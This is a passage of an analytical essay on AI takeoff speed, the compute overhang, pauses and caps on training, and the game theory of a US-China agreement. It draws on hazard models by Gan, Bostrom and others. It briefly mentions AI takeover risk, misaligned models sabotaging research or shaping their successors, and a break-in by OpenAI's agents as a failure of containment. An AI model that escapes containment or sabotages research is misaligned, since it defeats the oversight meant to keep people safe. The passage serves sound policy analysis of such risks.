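Using existing chips faster is the only kind of acceleration that makes takeoff longer, and it does so only with the low requirement. Developers then finish the ramp-up early in takeoff, and the rest of takeoff moves at the pace of chip production and algorithmic progress. With the high requirement, they finish the ramp-up long before takeoff whether or not they use chips faster, which is Riché's case of no change.

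In both columns, more chip production makes takeoff earlier and faster. In runs of the AI Futures Project's model, which does include AI's help with research, slowing compute growth makes takeoff later and slower. With Kokotajlo's settings, the Automated Coder arrives in 2030 and superintelligence follows 1.33 years later. If the compute for training and experiments stops growing at the start of 2027, the Automated Coder arrives in 2039 and superintelligence takes well over five more years. If growth stops at the start of 2029, the Automated Coder is delayed by only about a year, but superintelligence still takes another four years.

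Better algorithms make takeoff happen earlier without changing its length, as long as researchers keep making later discoveries at the same rate. They lengthen takeoff only if the discoveries come from a limited supply that AI would otherwise have used up during takeoff. Christiano had this in mind when he described neglected work on agents as dry tinder. He thought a lack of RLHF and chain-of-thought prompting was a particularly bad reason for progress to be slow, because developers could adopt such simple methods very quickly later.

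The dispute over Altman's chip plans depended on these distinctions. Altman had named a smaller compute overhang as a reason to build AGI soon. A year later, in early 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that he was seeking up to $7 trillion for chip production. Lovely predicted that Altman would never raise that much, but noted that even 1% of it would nearly double annual spending on chipmaking equipment. If takeoff needs close to all the computing power the world can supply, a chip shortage slows it down, and cheaper chips remove that constraint without improving anyone's knowledge of how to make AI safe.

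Logan Zoellner, a forum commenter, defended the plan by arguing that if capable AI already did much of the economy's work before AGI, the first AGI would find fewer easy opportunities to gain power. He considered any unused technology an overhang, so he thought advancing all technologies together would make the world safer. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, used two thought experiments to dispute that acceleration slows takeoff in general or that delay speeds it up. If the next century of technical progress happened overnight, AGI would arrive tomorrow and takeoff would last a day. If everyone hibernated for 20 years and then carried on, takeoff would come later but would be no faster.

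Byrnes thinks anyone who wants a slower takeoff has to identify a bottleneck and then speed up everything else. Most people who made the overhang argument, apparently including Altman, thought the bottleneck was chips, so building more chips is what they should have wanted least. Zoellner conceded that he might have gotten carried away with his "everything overhang" idea.

Another commenter, who works on AI chips, offered a better defence. Old chips idle in badly secured devices could suddenly become dangerous once somebody invented the right algorithm, whereas new AI chips would go straight into data centres, where developers would discover problems as they scaled up. The commenter added that a chip's design limits which kinds of model run well on it. Byrnes answered that factories can switch to other designs, and that more factories would also make general-purpose chips cheaper.

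The chip specialist then estimated that the plan would add the equivalent of 572 million workers a year, and admitted that this looked like a fast takeoff after all. But he didn't divide by the 20 chips he had assumed each AI worker would need. Doing so gives about 29 million a year, compared with about 3 million without the plan. This tenfold increase in the growth of AI labour still supports Byrnes's side.

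In a passage of his 2023 essay that got much less attention, Altman also wrote that the most advanced developers might at some point have to agree to limit the growth of compute used for new models. Such an agreement would preserve unused compute instead of using it up. He may have thought that the overhang mattered early on and that caution mattered more later, but the essay gives no way to tell when the priority should change.

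OpenAI has since designed its own chip, Jalapeño, for running models. In *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, Friar reports that it achieved more peak output per kilowatt than commercial systems did on the same public benchmark. Such a chip leaves as much room for larger training runs as before, but it lets a given amount of electricity run more copies of a model, which increases the AI labour available for research during takeoff.

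### What remains of the argument in 2026

The part of the argument about neglected work is much weaker now. Companies spend heavily on the agents that Christiano worried about in 2023, and agents write most of Anthropic's code. By his reasoning, c falls as investment in an area grows. There may be other neglected methods that would cause a jump if everyone adopted them at once, but anyone using this argument now has to identify them.

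Unused compute is also scarcer in some respects than it was. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) compares the recent spread of AI with that of the World Wide Web, which grew quickly because homes and offices already had computers and modems. Demand for AI has since pushed up the price of renting chips. But a leading company could still do a much larger training run by taking chips away from customers and experiments, so the market shortage doesn't mean the compute overhang is gone.

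The surge in investment since 2023 partly tests Christiano's prediction. Growth in chip sales has slowed sharply since then, as he would have expected once companies had bought up the available supply. The longer lead times described in Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* should slow that growth further. But overall progress did not slow, probably because better data and methods compensated.

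The answer depends mostly on how close the end of takeoff is. Soon after Altman published his essay, a reader in the forum discussion *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond* pointed out that with very short timelines, transformative AI would arrive while the overhang was large, because developers would still have plenty of room to increase their use of compute. Another reader thought Altman meant that if everyone stopped work for ten years, chips would improve so much that a small cluster could run AGI. Both readers can be right, because the first was comparing dates at which continuous work might succeed, and the second was comparing continuous work with a long stop.

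Using the worked example, we can calculate Christiano's break-even point for different distances. If developers raise their share of the world's chips three times as fast, they finish the ramp-up after about a year and a half, at 2.7 OOM above today's effective compute. Reaching that level at the normal pace would take ten months longer, so the world loses those ten months. Beyond that level progress is slower than it would have been, until the two paths meet at 5.2 OOM, and the world gets some of the time back:

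| Distance to the end of takeoff | Time lost before 2.7 OOM | Time regained after it | How valuable a regained month must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 OOM | 10.2 months | 2.3 months | 4.4 times a lost one |
| 4 OOM | 10.2 months | 5.2 months | 2.0 times |
| 5 OOM | 10.2 months | 9.3 months | 1.1 times |

Christiano's one-half corresponds to an end about 4 OOM away. If the end is 3.3 OOM away, as Crox's requirement implies, less than a quarter of the lost time is recovered. If it is 2.7 OOM away or less, none is recovered, and faster spending speeds up all of the remaining takeoff. The low requirements that now look more plausible therefore weaken the case for acceleration, but they also make catch-up after a cap dangerous. Both effects occur because developers would be using up spare chips during takeoff.

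At longer distances the trade looks better, and at 5 OOM it nearly breaks even without valuing later months more than earlier ones. Christiano's argument is strongest here. But the calculation assumes that the extra spending doesn't also pay for more chip factories. It probably would, because a company that takes chips away from its customers to train a larger model still wants to serve those customers, and chipmakers respond to higher prices. That would remove some of the regained time. Stronger models would also arrive sooner and could start improving algorithms, which would probably reduce the regained time further.

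Some critics oppose accelerating now, however much it would slow takeoff later. If Anyone Builds It's *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?* considers a version of the argument in which the most advanced AI always needs most of the world's computing hardware, so no breakthrough can suddenly allow thousands of fast copies to run. It calls this a "pretty bad argument" and racing ahead suicidal, because researchers are too far from knowing how to align such systems. On that view, an extra half-year with powerful AI is worth little if safety researchers needed the lost year to prepare for it.

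## Whether delay and a slower takeoff reduce risk

Christiano's break-even point depends on how much a later month is worth, which the length of takeoff doesn't determine. A slower takeoff gives people more months with dangerous models. That helps if they use the time to make the next models safer, but otherwise it only prolongs the danger. Knowing how a restriction changes the speed of takeoff is therefore not enough to tell whether it reduces risk.

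### Danger per month and danger per step

The usual way to add up danger over time is to treat it as a hazard, the chance per month that a catastrophe happens if it has not happened yet. The monthly hazards sum to a cumulative hazard H, and the probability of a catastrophe over the whole period is 1 − e^(−H). A hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives H = 0.12, or a probability of about 11%.

State hazard is the danger per month of having a model of a given capability in the world. The longer people use a model that might act against its developers' intentions, the more chances it has to do so. Step hazard is the danger, per unit of capability gained, of advancing to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. Binder (2021) notes in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* that Nick Bostrom introduced the distinction in *Superintelligence*, and that the philosopher Toby Ord later called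 step hazard "transition risk".

Suppose the state hazard is 0.01 a month throughout takeoff and all the steps together add 0.20. If takeoff lasts 18 months, the cumulative hazard is 18 × 0.01 + 0.20 = 0.38. If it lasts 36 months, state hazard doubles to 0.36, the steps still add 0.20, and the total is 0.56. Now let safety research lower both hazards at a continuous rate of 5% or 10% a month:

| Safety research | Probability of catastrophe, 18-month takeoff | Probability of catastrophe, 36-month takeoff |
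|---|---|---|
| Achieves nothing | 32% | 43% |
| Lowers hazards by 5% a month | 22% | 23% |
| Lowers hazards by 10% a month | 16% | 14% |

The slower takeoff is clearly worse if nobody learns anything, and better only if safety research is fairly productive. The example assumes a constant state hazard. If most of the danger instead came from the last and strongest models, more of it would remain for early research to reduce, and delay would look better.

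Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, apply the same accounting to technology as a whole. If any dangerous technology already exists, stagnation leaves people exposed to it indefinitely, whereas earlier studies mostly assumed that stagnation carries no risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimizes total risk is typically above zero and may be high. In a 2024 version of the paper, they gave two reasons: faster growth means less time at each level of technology, and richer societies are willing to sacrifice more for safety.

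Their argument is about accelerating all technology at once. A cap on AI training slows one technology while the others continue, so it can lengthen exposure to today's AI without lengthening exposure to, say, today's biotechnology. The argument also doesn't establish whether the best pace for AI is faster or slower than the current one.

### Gan's model of one laboratory

The economist Li Gan quantifies this trade-off in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a single-author working paper from November 2026. He used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and write the simulations, then checked the output himself.

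Capability, F, runs from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1 at TED-AI. It grows according to:

dF/dt = φ(F) × (x × K)^ε

K is the laboratory's compute, which doubles every six months, and x is the share of it that goes to capability research. At full speed, x is one half. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. Gan sets ε to 0.5, so four times as much research compute makes research twice as fast. The factor φ(F) represents AI's help with research and grows tenfold between the two endpoints. During an 18-month takeoff, compute grows eightfold, which makes research 2.8 times as fast. Multiplied by the tenfold gain from AI's help, this makes research 28 times as fast at the end as at the beginning.

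The danger at any moment is:

hazard per month = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

Here h is state hazard, k is step hazard per unit of capability, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Safety knowledge protects against every later model, and the hazard halves each time S rises by 0.69.

The numbers in these equations are judgments, not estimates. Gan takes three of the most important from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. In that example, a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months and has a 75% probability of catastrophe, which would fall to 40% if outside assessors limited the risk each company could take. Gan treats those limits as a 12-month pause and sets the productivity of safety research to match the 40% figure. A month of research at the usual share then removes 8.3% of all later hazard. He also assumes that state and step hazard contribute equally, and that three quarters of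 the danger comes in the short upper half of the capability scale.

Other sources put the risk much lower. Gan cites the forecasting group Samotsvety's 25% estimate of AI takeover by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%. His percentages follow from one set of judgments, so the direction of an effect deserves more attention than its size.

### Why progress is faster after a pause

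We can rearrange the growth equation so that capability is on one side and time on the other:

dF/φ(F) = (x × K)^0.5 dt

The left side depends only on which levels the laboratory crosses, so moving between two given levels takes the same amount of accumulated research whenever the laboratory does it. If x stays the same, the right side doubles every 12 months, because compute quadruples in that time. The research accumulated by month t is then proportional to 2^(t/12) − 1.

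A laboratory that pauses for the first 12 months misses 2^(12/12) − 1 = 1 unit of research and has to make it up later. If it would have reached some level in month t, it now reaches that level in month t′, where:

2^(t′/12) = 2^(t/12) + 1

Without the pause, takeoff ends in month 18, when 2^(t/12) is 2.83. With the pause, it ends in month 23.2, when 2^(t/12) is 3.83. The laboratory therefore finishes only 5.2 months late after waiting a year, recovering a little over half of the lost time. When it resumes, it has four times the compute and progresses twice as fast as it would have at the same level without the pause. By the end, it is only 35% faster. It crosses the dangerous upper half of the scale in 2.1 months instead of 2.9.

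Growing compute also limits how much a laboratory can delay takeoff by doing less research. In the companion paper *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) calculates that cutting the research share from 50% to 25% delays the end of takeoff only from month 18 to month 22.1.

### A pause when safety research achieves nothing

In Gan's model, a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, from 75% to about 70%, even if safety research is useless. To keep the comparison simple, Gan rescales the hazards in this case so that full speed still carries a 75% risk.

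This happens because the laboratory waits while the hazard is low and moves faster once it is high. The first model has a state hazard of 0.00235 a month and the last one about 0.6, roughly 250 times as much. Twelve months with the first model add 0.028 to the cumulative hazard, while crossing the later levels faster saves 0.201. The net saving of 0.173 is an eighth of the cumulative hazard at full speed, 1.386. If the full-speed risk were 10% instead of 75%, the same proportional saving would lower it by only about one percentage point.

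A later pause holds the world at a more dangerous level and leaves less risk to avoid afterwards. In Gan's scenario, a pause that begins in month 12.8 adds as much risk as it avoids, and one that begins in month 15 raises the probability of catastrophe by 7.7 percentage points. With a 36-month takeoff, an immediate pause lowers that probability by 2.3 points, and a pause has no net effect if it begins in month 30.

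If safety research is useless, slowing the whole takeoff raises the risk, whereas an early pause lowers it. When the laboratory holds research to 7.7% of its compute, takeoff lasts 30 months and the risk rises by 5.4 points, because the laboratory spends longer at every level, including the most dangerous ones. The pause helps in this case only because catch-up makes the later takeoff faster, which weakens the argument that catch-up is a reason to fear a pause.

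The result is sensitive to two modelling choices. Without the rescaling, the full-speed risk would be 99.6% if safety research were useless, and an immediate pause would lower it by less than half a percentage point. Gan also stops counting danger when takeoff ends, on the assumption that a TED-AI still under control can help to align its successors. Hurrying through the last levels therefore ends the danger sooner. If the final model stayed as dangerous as before, finishing sooner would not end the danger, and even a late pause could help by keeping the world with a less dangerous model for longer.

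### If danger rises faster than speed

Gan assumes that the monthly step hazard is proportional to speed. Under this assumption, a laboratory that moves twice as fast faces twice the step hazard per month for half as many months, so rushing does not change the total.

There are good reasons to think that faster AI development increases total risk. Evaluators need time to test each model, and a laboratory in a hurry may train the next one before they finish. Governments and defenders also need time to adapt. Doubling the speed of development halves the number of months it takes, so total risk rises if the risk per month more than doubles.

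If we rerun the calculation with a step hazard that grows with the square of speed, keeping the full-speed risk at 75%, an immediate 12-month pause raises the probability of catastrophe by 2.7 percentage points instead of lowering it by 4.7. The faster steps after the pause add 0.287 to the cumulative hazard and the wait adds 0.028, while spending less time at each level removes 0.201, for a net increase of 0.114. The pause would break even if doubling the speed roughly tripled the monthly step hazard. Nobody has evidence precise enough to tell whether the hazard in real development grows faster or slower than that.

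Trammell and Aschenbrenner identify the same condition. In a passage that 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) reproduces, they explain that just doing risky experiments sooner doesn't change their total risk, but faster growth increases it if the hazard is strictly convex, meaning it rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. Even then, the growth rate that minimizes risk is above zero as long as there is any state risk.

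A cap on training runs could be worse than Gan's pause in this respect. Capability rises smoothly in his model, but a developer with a large compute overhang might skip intermediate sizes and train a much larger system. If one large step is more dangerous than several small ones with testing after each, the benefit of moving quickly through those capability levels disappears sooner.

### Waiting without a rush afterwards

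A laboratory with more compute does not have to move faster. After a year's wait it has four times as much, so one eighth of its compute now equals the half it would have used for capability research a year earlier. As its compute keeps growing at the old rate, that eighth keeps matching the original amount. The laboratory then reaches every level exactly 12 months late and at the original pace. Gan calls this a replay. In general, after a wait of τ months:

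research share needed = original share × 2^(−τ/6)

The replay leaves seven eighths of the laboratory's compute for other uses, compared with half at full speed. If the laboratory uses all of it for safety research, each later model arrives with much more protection. The replay also takes each step at the same speed as before, so it adds no step hazard, however steeply danger rises with speed.

The next table compares outcomes if safety research is useless with outcomes if it is as productive as Gan's scenario assumes. Each pause lasts 12 months and starts at the Automated Coder, except in the second row, where it starts six weeks later.

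| What the laboratory does | Risk if safety research achieves nothing | Risk at the assumed productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Never pauses | 75% | 75% |
| Moves research compute to safety during the pause, then resumes with half its compute in research | 70% | 20% |
| Does the same during the pause, then replays with the usual 5% for safety | 76% | 15% |
| Puts all compute into safety during the pause, then replays with all spare compute in safety | 76% | 2% |

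If safety research is useless, a replay is slightly worse than never pausing, because the laboratory does not make up the time it spent waiting. But the replay loses less than one percentage point in that case, and it gains 60 or more points if the research works. Someone quite doubtful about safety research could therefore still reasonably choose the replay.

In the safest version, customers receive nothing until takeoff ends in month 30, and the laboratory gives up 13% of the value of its services over five years. At the assumed productivity, Gan finds a plan that gives up only 4.1% of that value, with a risk of 8%. The laboratory learns for seven and a half months and then puts 21% of its compute into capability research, 40% into safety and 39% into serving customers. Gan chose this plan to keep the monthly hazard below a fixed ceiling, not to minimise total risk.

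The model includes nothing that would make a laboratory choose the replay. A laboratory that resumes with half its compute in research gets the final AI model almost seven months sooner, and a regulator may find it hard to tell safety research from capability research. The replay also requires compute to keep growing during the pause, because it uses the same idle chips that create the overhang. A cap that reduced chip orders would therefore leave less compute for both safety research and a rush.

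A cap on single training runs is also milder than the pause in Gan's model, which stops all capability research. Under a cap, developers would keep improving algorithms and the permitted models would keep getting stronger. State hazard would therefore rise during the delay, and less of the freed compute would go to safety unless the rules required it.

### When a pause is worth most

Gan's model gives a simple value for a short pause followed by a replay:

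hazard saved per month of pause = m × A − w

The value of pausing for a month is mA − w, where m is the safety knowledge gained each month, A is the hazard still ahead and w is the state hazard of waiting. At the start of takeoff, with the usual safety share, this value is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002 = 0.117. It falls as takeoff proceeds, because less danger remains for new knowledge to prevent and waiting with the current model becomes more dangerous. From month 15.9 on, a pause does more harm than good.

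This contradicts the common view that time is most valuable near the end. Gan therefore tests what happens when stronger models make safety research more productive, and when early knowledge partly loses its value for later models. In each case the laboratory pauses for 12 months and then replays, and the full-speed risk is 75%:

| Growth in safety productivity over takeoff | Knowledge that still works at the end | Best month to pause | Fall in risk, immediate pause | Fall in risk, best pause |
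|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | All | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Threefold | All | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| None | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Threefold | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

Waiting for better models before pausing helps noticeably only when both changes occur together, and even then it gains just three points over an immediate pause. With a 36-month takeoff, the advantage grows to about six points for a pause that begins in month 26. Whether the laboratory pauses at all matters more than how early it pauses, as long as it doesn't wait until the last few months.

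Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, comes down on the side of a late pause. His first model has a single launch date. Before launch people die at today's rate, about one in 40 a year. A successful launch lowers the rate to one in 1,400, while a failed one kills everybody. Safety research reduces the risk of failure over time, and the launch date that gives people now alive the most expected years of life is:

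waiting time = (1/r) × ln[p × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

The initial risk is p, safety research lowers it at the rate r, and m₀ and m₁ are the death rates before and after launch. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once. For an initial risk of 50%, the formula gives:

| Reduction in risk per year | Best waiting time |
|---|---|
| 1% | None |
| 10% | 9.4 years |
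| 50% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years |

Delay is most valuable when safety research moves at a moderate pace. It has little value when research is very slow, because waiting changes almost nothing, or when research is very fast, because the work is soon done anyway.

Bostrom then lets the rate of safety progress vary. Before AGI exists, researchers can study only its predecessors. Once it exists, they can test the real system, adjust it and use its abilities in their own work. He expects this to produce a "safety windfall": very fast progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then diminishing returns. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it. In some, it is worth speeding up the earlier phase to reach the windfall sooner. He adds that pausing too early may look pointless and make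 people less willing to support a pause when it would help.

The two models disagree mainly about what is dangerous during a late pause. In Bostrom's model, the AI risk comes at launch, so a finished system that nobody has deployed does no harm, and the main harm from waiting is ordinary deaths. In Gan's, a powerful model is a danger every month it exists, so a late pause is attractive if developers can keep the model securely contained while they study it. The break-in by OpenAI's agents in July is a reason to doubt that they can. Bostrom considers a doubling of the background death rate once AGI is possible, which shortens the best pause only modestly, but Gan's state hazard rises far more than that.

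Bostrom's recommendation also depends on whose interests count. He considers only people alive today, for whom each year of delay means many deaths that AI might have prevented. Including future generations would make a small reduction in extinction risk worth a much longer wait. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that he left that perspective for later work and that it matters for the overall judgment. In *full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

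### Does safety research need more time or stronger models?

Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe, and it is hard to see how anyone could do so directly. The case for doing safety research with stronger models rests mostly on arguments like Bostrom's and on developers' experience. Gan cites Amodei's view that safety researchers get much more done with current models than with earlier ones, but points out that this gives a regulator no number to use. IFP's example of Anthropic's models outperforming two human researchers on an open safety problem is a direct comparison, but it covers one problem with a measurable result and is weak evidence about work whose success is harder to judge.

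Stronger models speed up capability research as well as safety research. The best timing for a pause depends on how much safety work gets done before the next dangerous model arrives. If AI made both kinds of research ten times as fast, safety researchers would do as much work between capability advances as before, but governments and defenders would have a tenth of the time to respond. The strongest case for a late pause is that it would avoid this problem if it stopped capability research but left strong models available for safety research.

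More time helps in ways that extra compute cannot easily replace. People learn from models already in use and train new researchers, and some faults appear only after months of ordinary use. Gan assumes that half of normal learning needs no dedicated compute and that the rest has diminishing returns. Under these assumptions, moving all of a laboratory's compute into safety research increases the share devoted to safety twentyfold but makes learning only 2.7 times as fast. Diminishing returns of some kind seem likely, but the specific values are assumptions.

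In Gan's scenario, how productive safety research must be before slowing down is worthwhile depends on how the laboratory slows down. Slowing takeoff by a year, with a quarter of all compute in safety research, lowers the risk even if that research is much less productive than Gan assumes, but not if it is nearly useless. At a quarter of the assumed productivity, a month of research removes about 2% of later hazard, and the slower takeoff lowers the risk by 15 percentage points. A year's pause with extra safety research lowers it by 21. At a hundredth of the assumed productivity, a month of research removes less than 0.1% of later hazard, and the slower takeoff raises the risk from 75% to almost 80%.

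A ceiling on the monthly hazard leaves less room for error about how productive safety research will be. In Gan's version, the laboratory slows down just enough to stay below the ceiling and moves the freed compute into safety research. With the full-speed risk again set at 75%, this raises the risk by 6.6 percentage points if the research is half as productive as assumed, and by 20 points if it is a quarter as productive. The laboratory has to slow down so much that the lower monthly hazard adds up over many more months to a higher total risk.

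All these figures assume that safety knowledge carries over fully to stronger models. That assumption may be easier to check than how productive the research is, because a laboratory can take a method developed on one generation of models and measure how well it works on the next. If most methods keep working, a delay before takeoff can do a lot of good. If most fail, safety researchers need time with models close to the dangerous ones, and a cap that holds models well below that level would help much less.

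## How the form of a restriction and the presence of rivals change its effect

The examples so far have mostly capped the size of single training runs for every developer. Governments could restrict AI in other ways, which would let different resources keep growing in the meantime. Most restrictions would also not cover some developers, at least at first.

### What each kind of restriction lets accumulate

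| Restriction | What keeps growing while it applies | What its end releases |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap on training runs | Chips, algorithms, copies of the permitted models | All the accumulated chips, plus methods that need large runs |
| Cap that rises gradually | The same, and the runs themselves | Only the remaining gap between the limit and the available chips |
| Limit on chip production | Algorithms | Little at first, because new factories take years |
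| Limit on the chips one company may own | The world's chips, algorithms | Chips that large companies can buy or rent from others |
| Minimum shares of compute for customers and safety | Chips, services, safety knowledge and, more slowly, capabilities | A fixed multiple of research compute |
| Lag on the models used for AI research | Chips, algorithms, new models for customers | The research ability of the newest models |
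| Ceiling on risk | Chips, safety methods, capabilities that assessors accept | Spare compute, probably when models are already strong |

The overhang grows as long as a fixed cap lasts. The 16-fold gap calculated earlier for a three-year cap would reach almost 100-fold after five years.

With a minimum share, the jump in research compute at repeal doesn't grow the longer the rule lasts. Suppose a company uses half its compute for capability research and a new rule limits that research to 5%. Repeal would multiply its research compute by ten, whether the rule had lasted one year or five. The amount of compute in the permitted 5% grows as the company adds chips, and after two and a half years it matches what the company used for research before the rule. A minimum share therefore leads to a smaller jump at repeal than a long cap does, but it allows more progress while it is in force.

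A limit on chip production works like the earlier frozen-chips example. A limit on chip ownership is much weaker, because factories keep supplying everyone else.

How much a lag on research models slows research depends on the speed of takeoff. In the 18-month takeoff of *Agreements Have a Clock*, Li Gan's companion to his model of one laboratory, using a nine-month-old model would make research a third slower in month 9 but 85% slower in month 18. These figures compare models developed at full speed. With the lag in force, models nine months apart would differ less, and research speed would jump less when the rule ended.

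### The AI Futures Project's proposals for the United States

Lifland and colleagues tentatively propose four rules for American companies. The simplest is a temporary pause on training, during which companies must use all their compute to run models for outside customers. It needs little preparation, but companies could stockpile training data beforehand, and their engineers could keep making the permitted models more efficient. When training resumed, the companies would have that data and more chips.

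The next proposal requires companies to use at least 70% of their compute for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, which leaves at most 5% for capability research. Auditors inside the companies would check these shares. Companies could not train on customers' data or buy AI-generated data, since either would let them use customer services as hidden training work.

Safety research is harder to check, because much of it also improves capabilities. Lifland and colleagues would therefore make companies publish the code and results, with limited exceptions. A company that used this compute for capability research would then be using its own compute to produce results that also helped its competitors. But companies might keep their best methods out of published experiments, which would make the safety work less relevant to their strongest models. The minimum share of compute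 for safety research would start at about 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies misused all of it. In their modelling, Lifland and colleagues assume that the full 25% would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute used directly for capability research.

An alternative to minimum shares is to require companies to do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Customers would then get new models before the developer's own researchers could use them. The rule would also delay when a misaligned model could sabotage research or shape its successor. If AI barely speeds up research, the rule would barely slow companies' research, so people who doubt that a fast takeoff is coming have less reason to oppose it. Auditors would have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research.

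The fourth rule caps risk. Independent assessors would estimate the risk each company poses, and the government would require that risk to stay below a limit, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. Lifland and colleagues call this limit enormously high. American aviation rules, by comparison, allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

They still consider a well-run ceiling the best of the four, because it would slow companies more near the end and reward them for choosing safer designs. Most of the time gained through fixed compute shares comes early, when models are weaker. However, a fixed share, though cruder, is harder to abuse, because a ceiling depends on assessors' judgement, which companies could influence and a hostile government could use against a particular firm.

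### How restraint uses up a lead

If a country restricts its own developers, its rivals keep advancing, so the restriction can last only as long as the country accepts a shrinking lead. Lifland and colleagues estimate that America leads China by four to eight months. They estimate that China would need longer than that, about a year, to catch up if American development stopped, because much of its progress comes from copying American models and methods, and a halt would leave it with less to copy.

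Gan turns this into an equation. Let G be the gap in capability, a the speed of the follower's own research and δ the fraction of the gap that it closes each month by copying. When the leader stops, the gap shrinks at the rate a + δG. If a stays constant, the follower catches up after:

time to catch up = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

Copying is fast while the gap is wide and slows as the gap narrows, so the follower has to close the last part of the gap mostly through its own research. Gan also lets the follower's research accelerate. He sets the follower six months behind and fits the model to a catch-up time of 12 months, which implies that copying supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress, a share nobody has measured directly.

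This also means that better security can delay the follower more than restrictions on its hardware can. In the model, halving the rate of copying lengthens the catch-up time by 2.9 months, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens it by only 1.3 months. Gan doesn't model how costly or difficult each measure would be, and the two may differ greatly.

A leader that slows down without stopping can keep some lead indefinitely. In Gan's calibration, it has to devote about 0.86% of its compute to capability research to do so. This share is very low because the follower's research is so weak. But the lead becomes tiny, which leaves the leader almost no time to respond if the follower speeds up.

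A lead used up early is also unavailable later, when time with strong models may matter more. Lifland and colleagues accept this, but point out that a leader that doesn't slow down may lose its lead anyway if spies steal its strongest models. Slowing development while security improves could leave the United States further ahead when models reach dangerous capability levels.

They expect domestic restraint to gain about a year, after which the United States could speed up again if China threatened to overtake it. The overhang after one year would be modest compared with the overhang after a long international agreement, but the restriction would end suddenly, just when the government wanted developers to hurry.

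### Rules that look safer until a rival races

Gan also compares rules for the leader when the follower continues at full speed. In the table, the world's risk is the probability that either country causes a catastrophe. The middle columns assume that the first country to finish takeoff ends the danger from both, perhaps through a defensive measure. The last column assumes that the other country's takeoff continues to its end.

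| Rule for the leader | World's risk if the first finisher ends the danger | Part caused by the follower | World's risk if both countries finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 13 points | 99% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 29% | 10 points | 94% |
| 5% of compute for capabilities, 25% for safety | 41% | 31 points | 86% |
| Lag on research models | 87% | 36 points | 97% |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 47 points | 99% |

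With no rival, the risk ceiling lowers the leader's own risk from 75% to 65%, and the lag lowers it to 68%. With a racing follower, both rules raise the world's risk because they slow the leader late in takeoff. The follower then draws close while its models are very capable and its safety research is still behind. This is the opposite of Lifland and colleagues' argument for slowing down late.

The 5% share does better partly because it spreads the delay over the whole takeoff, but mostly because of the safety research that comes with it. If safety research stays at its usual 5%, the best constant share for capabilities gives a risk of 57%.

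The percentages are high because full-speed development already has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe in this scenario. Gan also assumes that the follower learns about safety at half the leader's rate. The last column shows how much the risk depends on what happens after one country finishes. If the leader cannot make the follower's AI safe, no domestic rule in the table brings the risk below 86%, which is a reason to seek an agreement.

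### An agreement with a shrinking response time

Under an agreement, both countries stop advancing capabilities, so neither loses ground while both comply. The danger is that one secretly resumes. Its rival can respond only if it discovers the breach in time, and the growing chip stock shortens that time even though the visible gap stays the same. In Gan's example, compute doubles every six months. A follower that starts cheating at the beginning of the pause needs 12 months to catch the halted leader, but only 8.6 months if it starts after one year and 5.7 months if it starts after two.

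Gan then asks how long both governments would choose to keep the agreement. He assigns each of them these payoffs:

- 3.2 for advancing undetected while the other waits
- 2.5 for a pause that both respect, before the cost of monitoring
- 1.0 for an open race
- 0.6 for waiting while the other advances

A cheat that the other side discovers in time gets 1.0, because the other side restarts and the race resumes. Suppose monitoring finds a breach at an average rate of m times a month, and the other side can still respond for w months. Cheating then goes undetected for long enough with probability e^(−mw). Compliance is at least as good as cheating when:

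2.5 ≥ 1.0 + 2.2 × e^(−mw)

Voluntary cooperation requires mw to be at least 0.383, where m is the level of monitoring and w is the response time in months. Monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27m, and neither will accept a reduction larger than the 1.5 it gains from cooperation, so m can be at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056. The response time must therefore be at least 0.383/0.056, or about 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.9 months in month 18.9, after which voluntary cooperation fails.

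At the lowest level of monitoring that deters a rational government, a secret advance would still succeed 68% of the time, so deterrence here does not require reliable detection. A country that wanted better protection would have to pay for more monitoring, and the agreement would end sooner.

Changing one input at a time gives:

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
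| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Copying supplies 41% of the follower's initial progress instead of 81% | 2.5 |
| The leader could also cheat faster as its compute grows | 12.4 |

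Equal safety research makes the pause safer, so each side has more to lose from a race. Closer rivals have less time to respond, since a follower that relies on its own research doesn't slow down as it approaches the leader.

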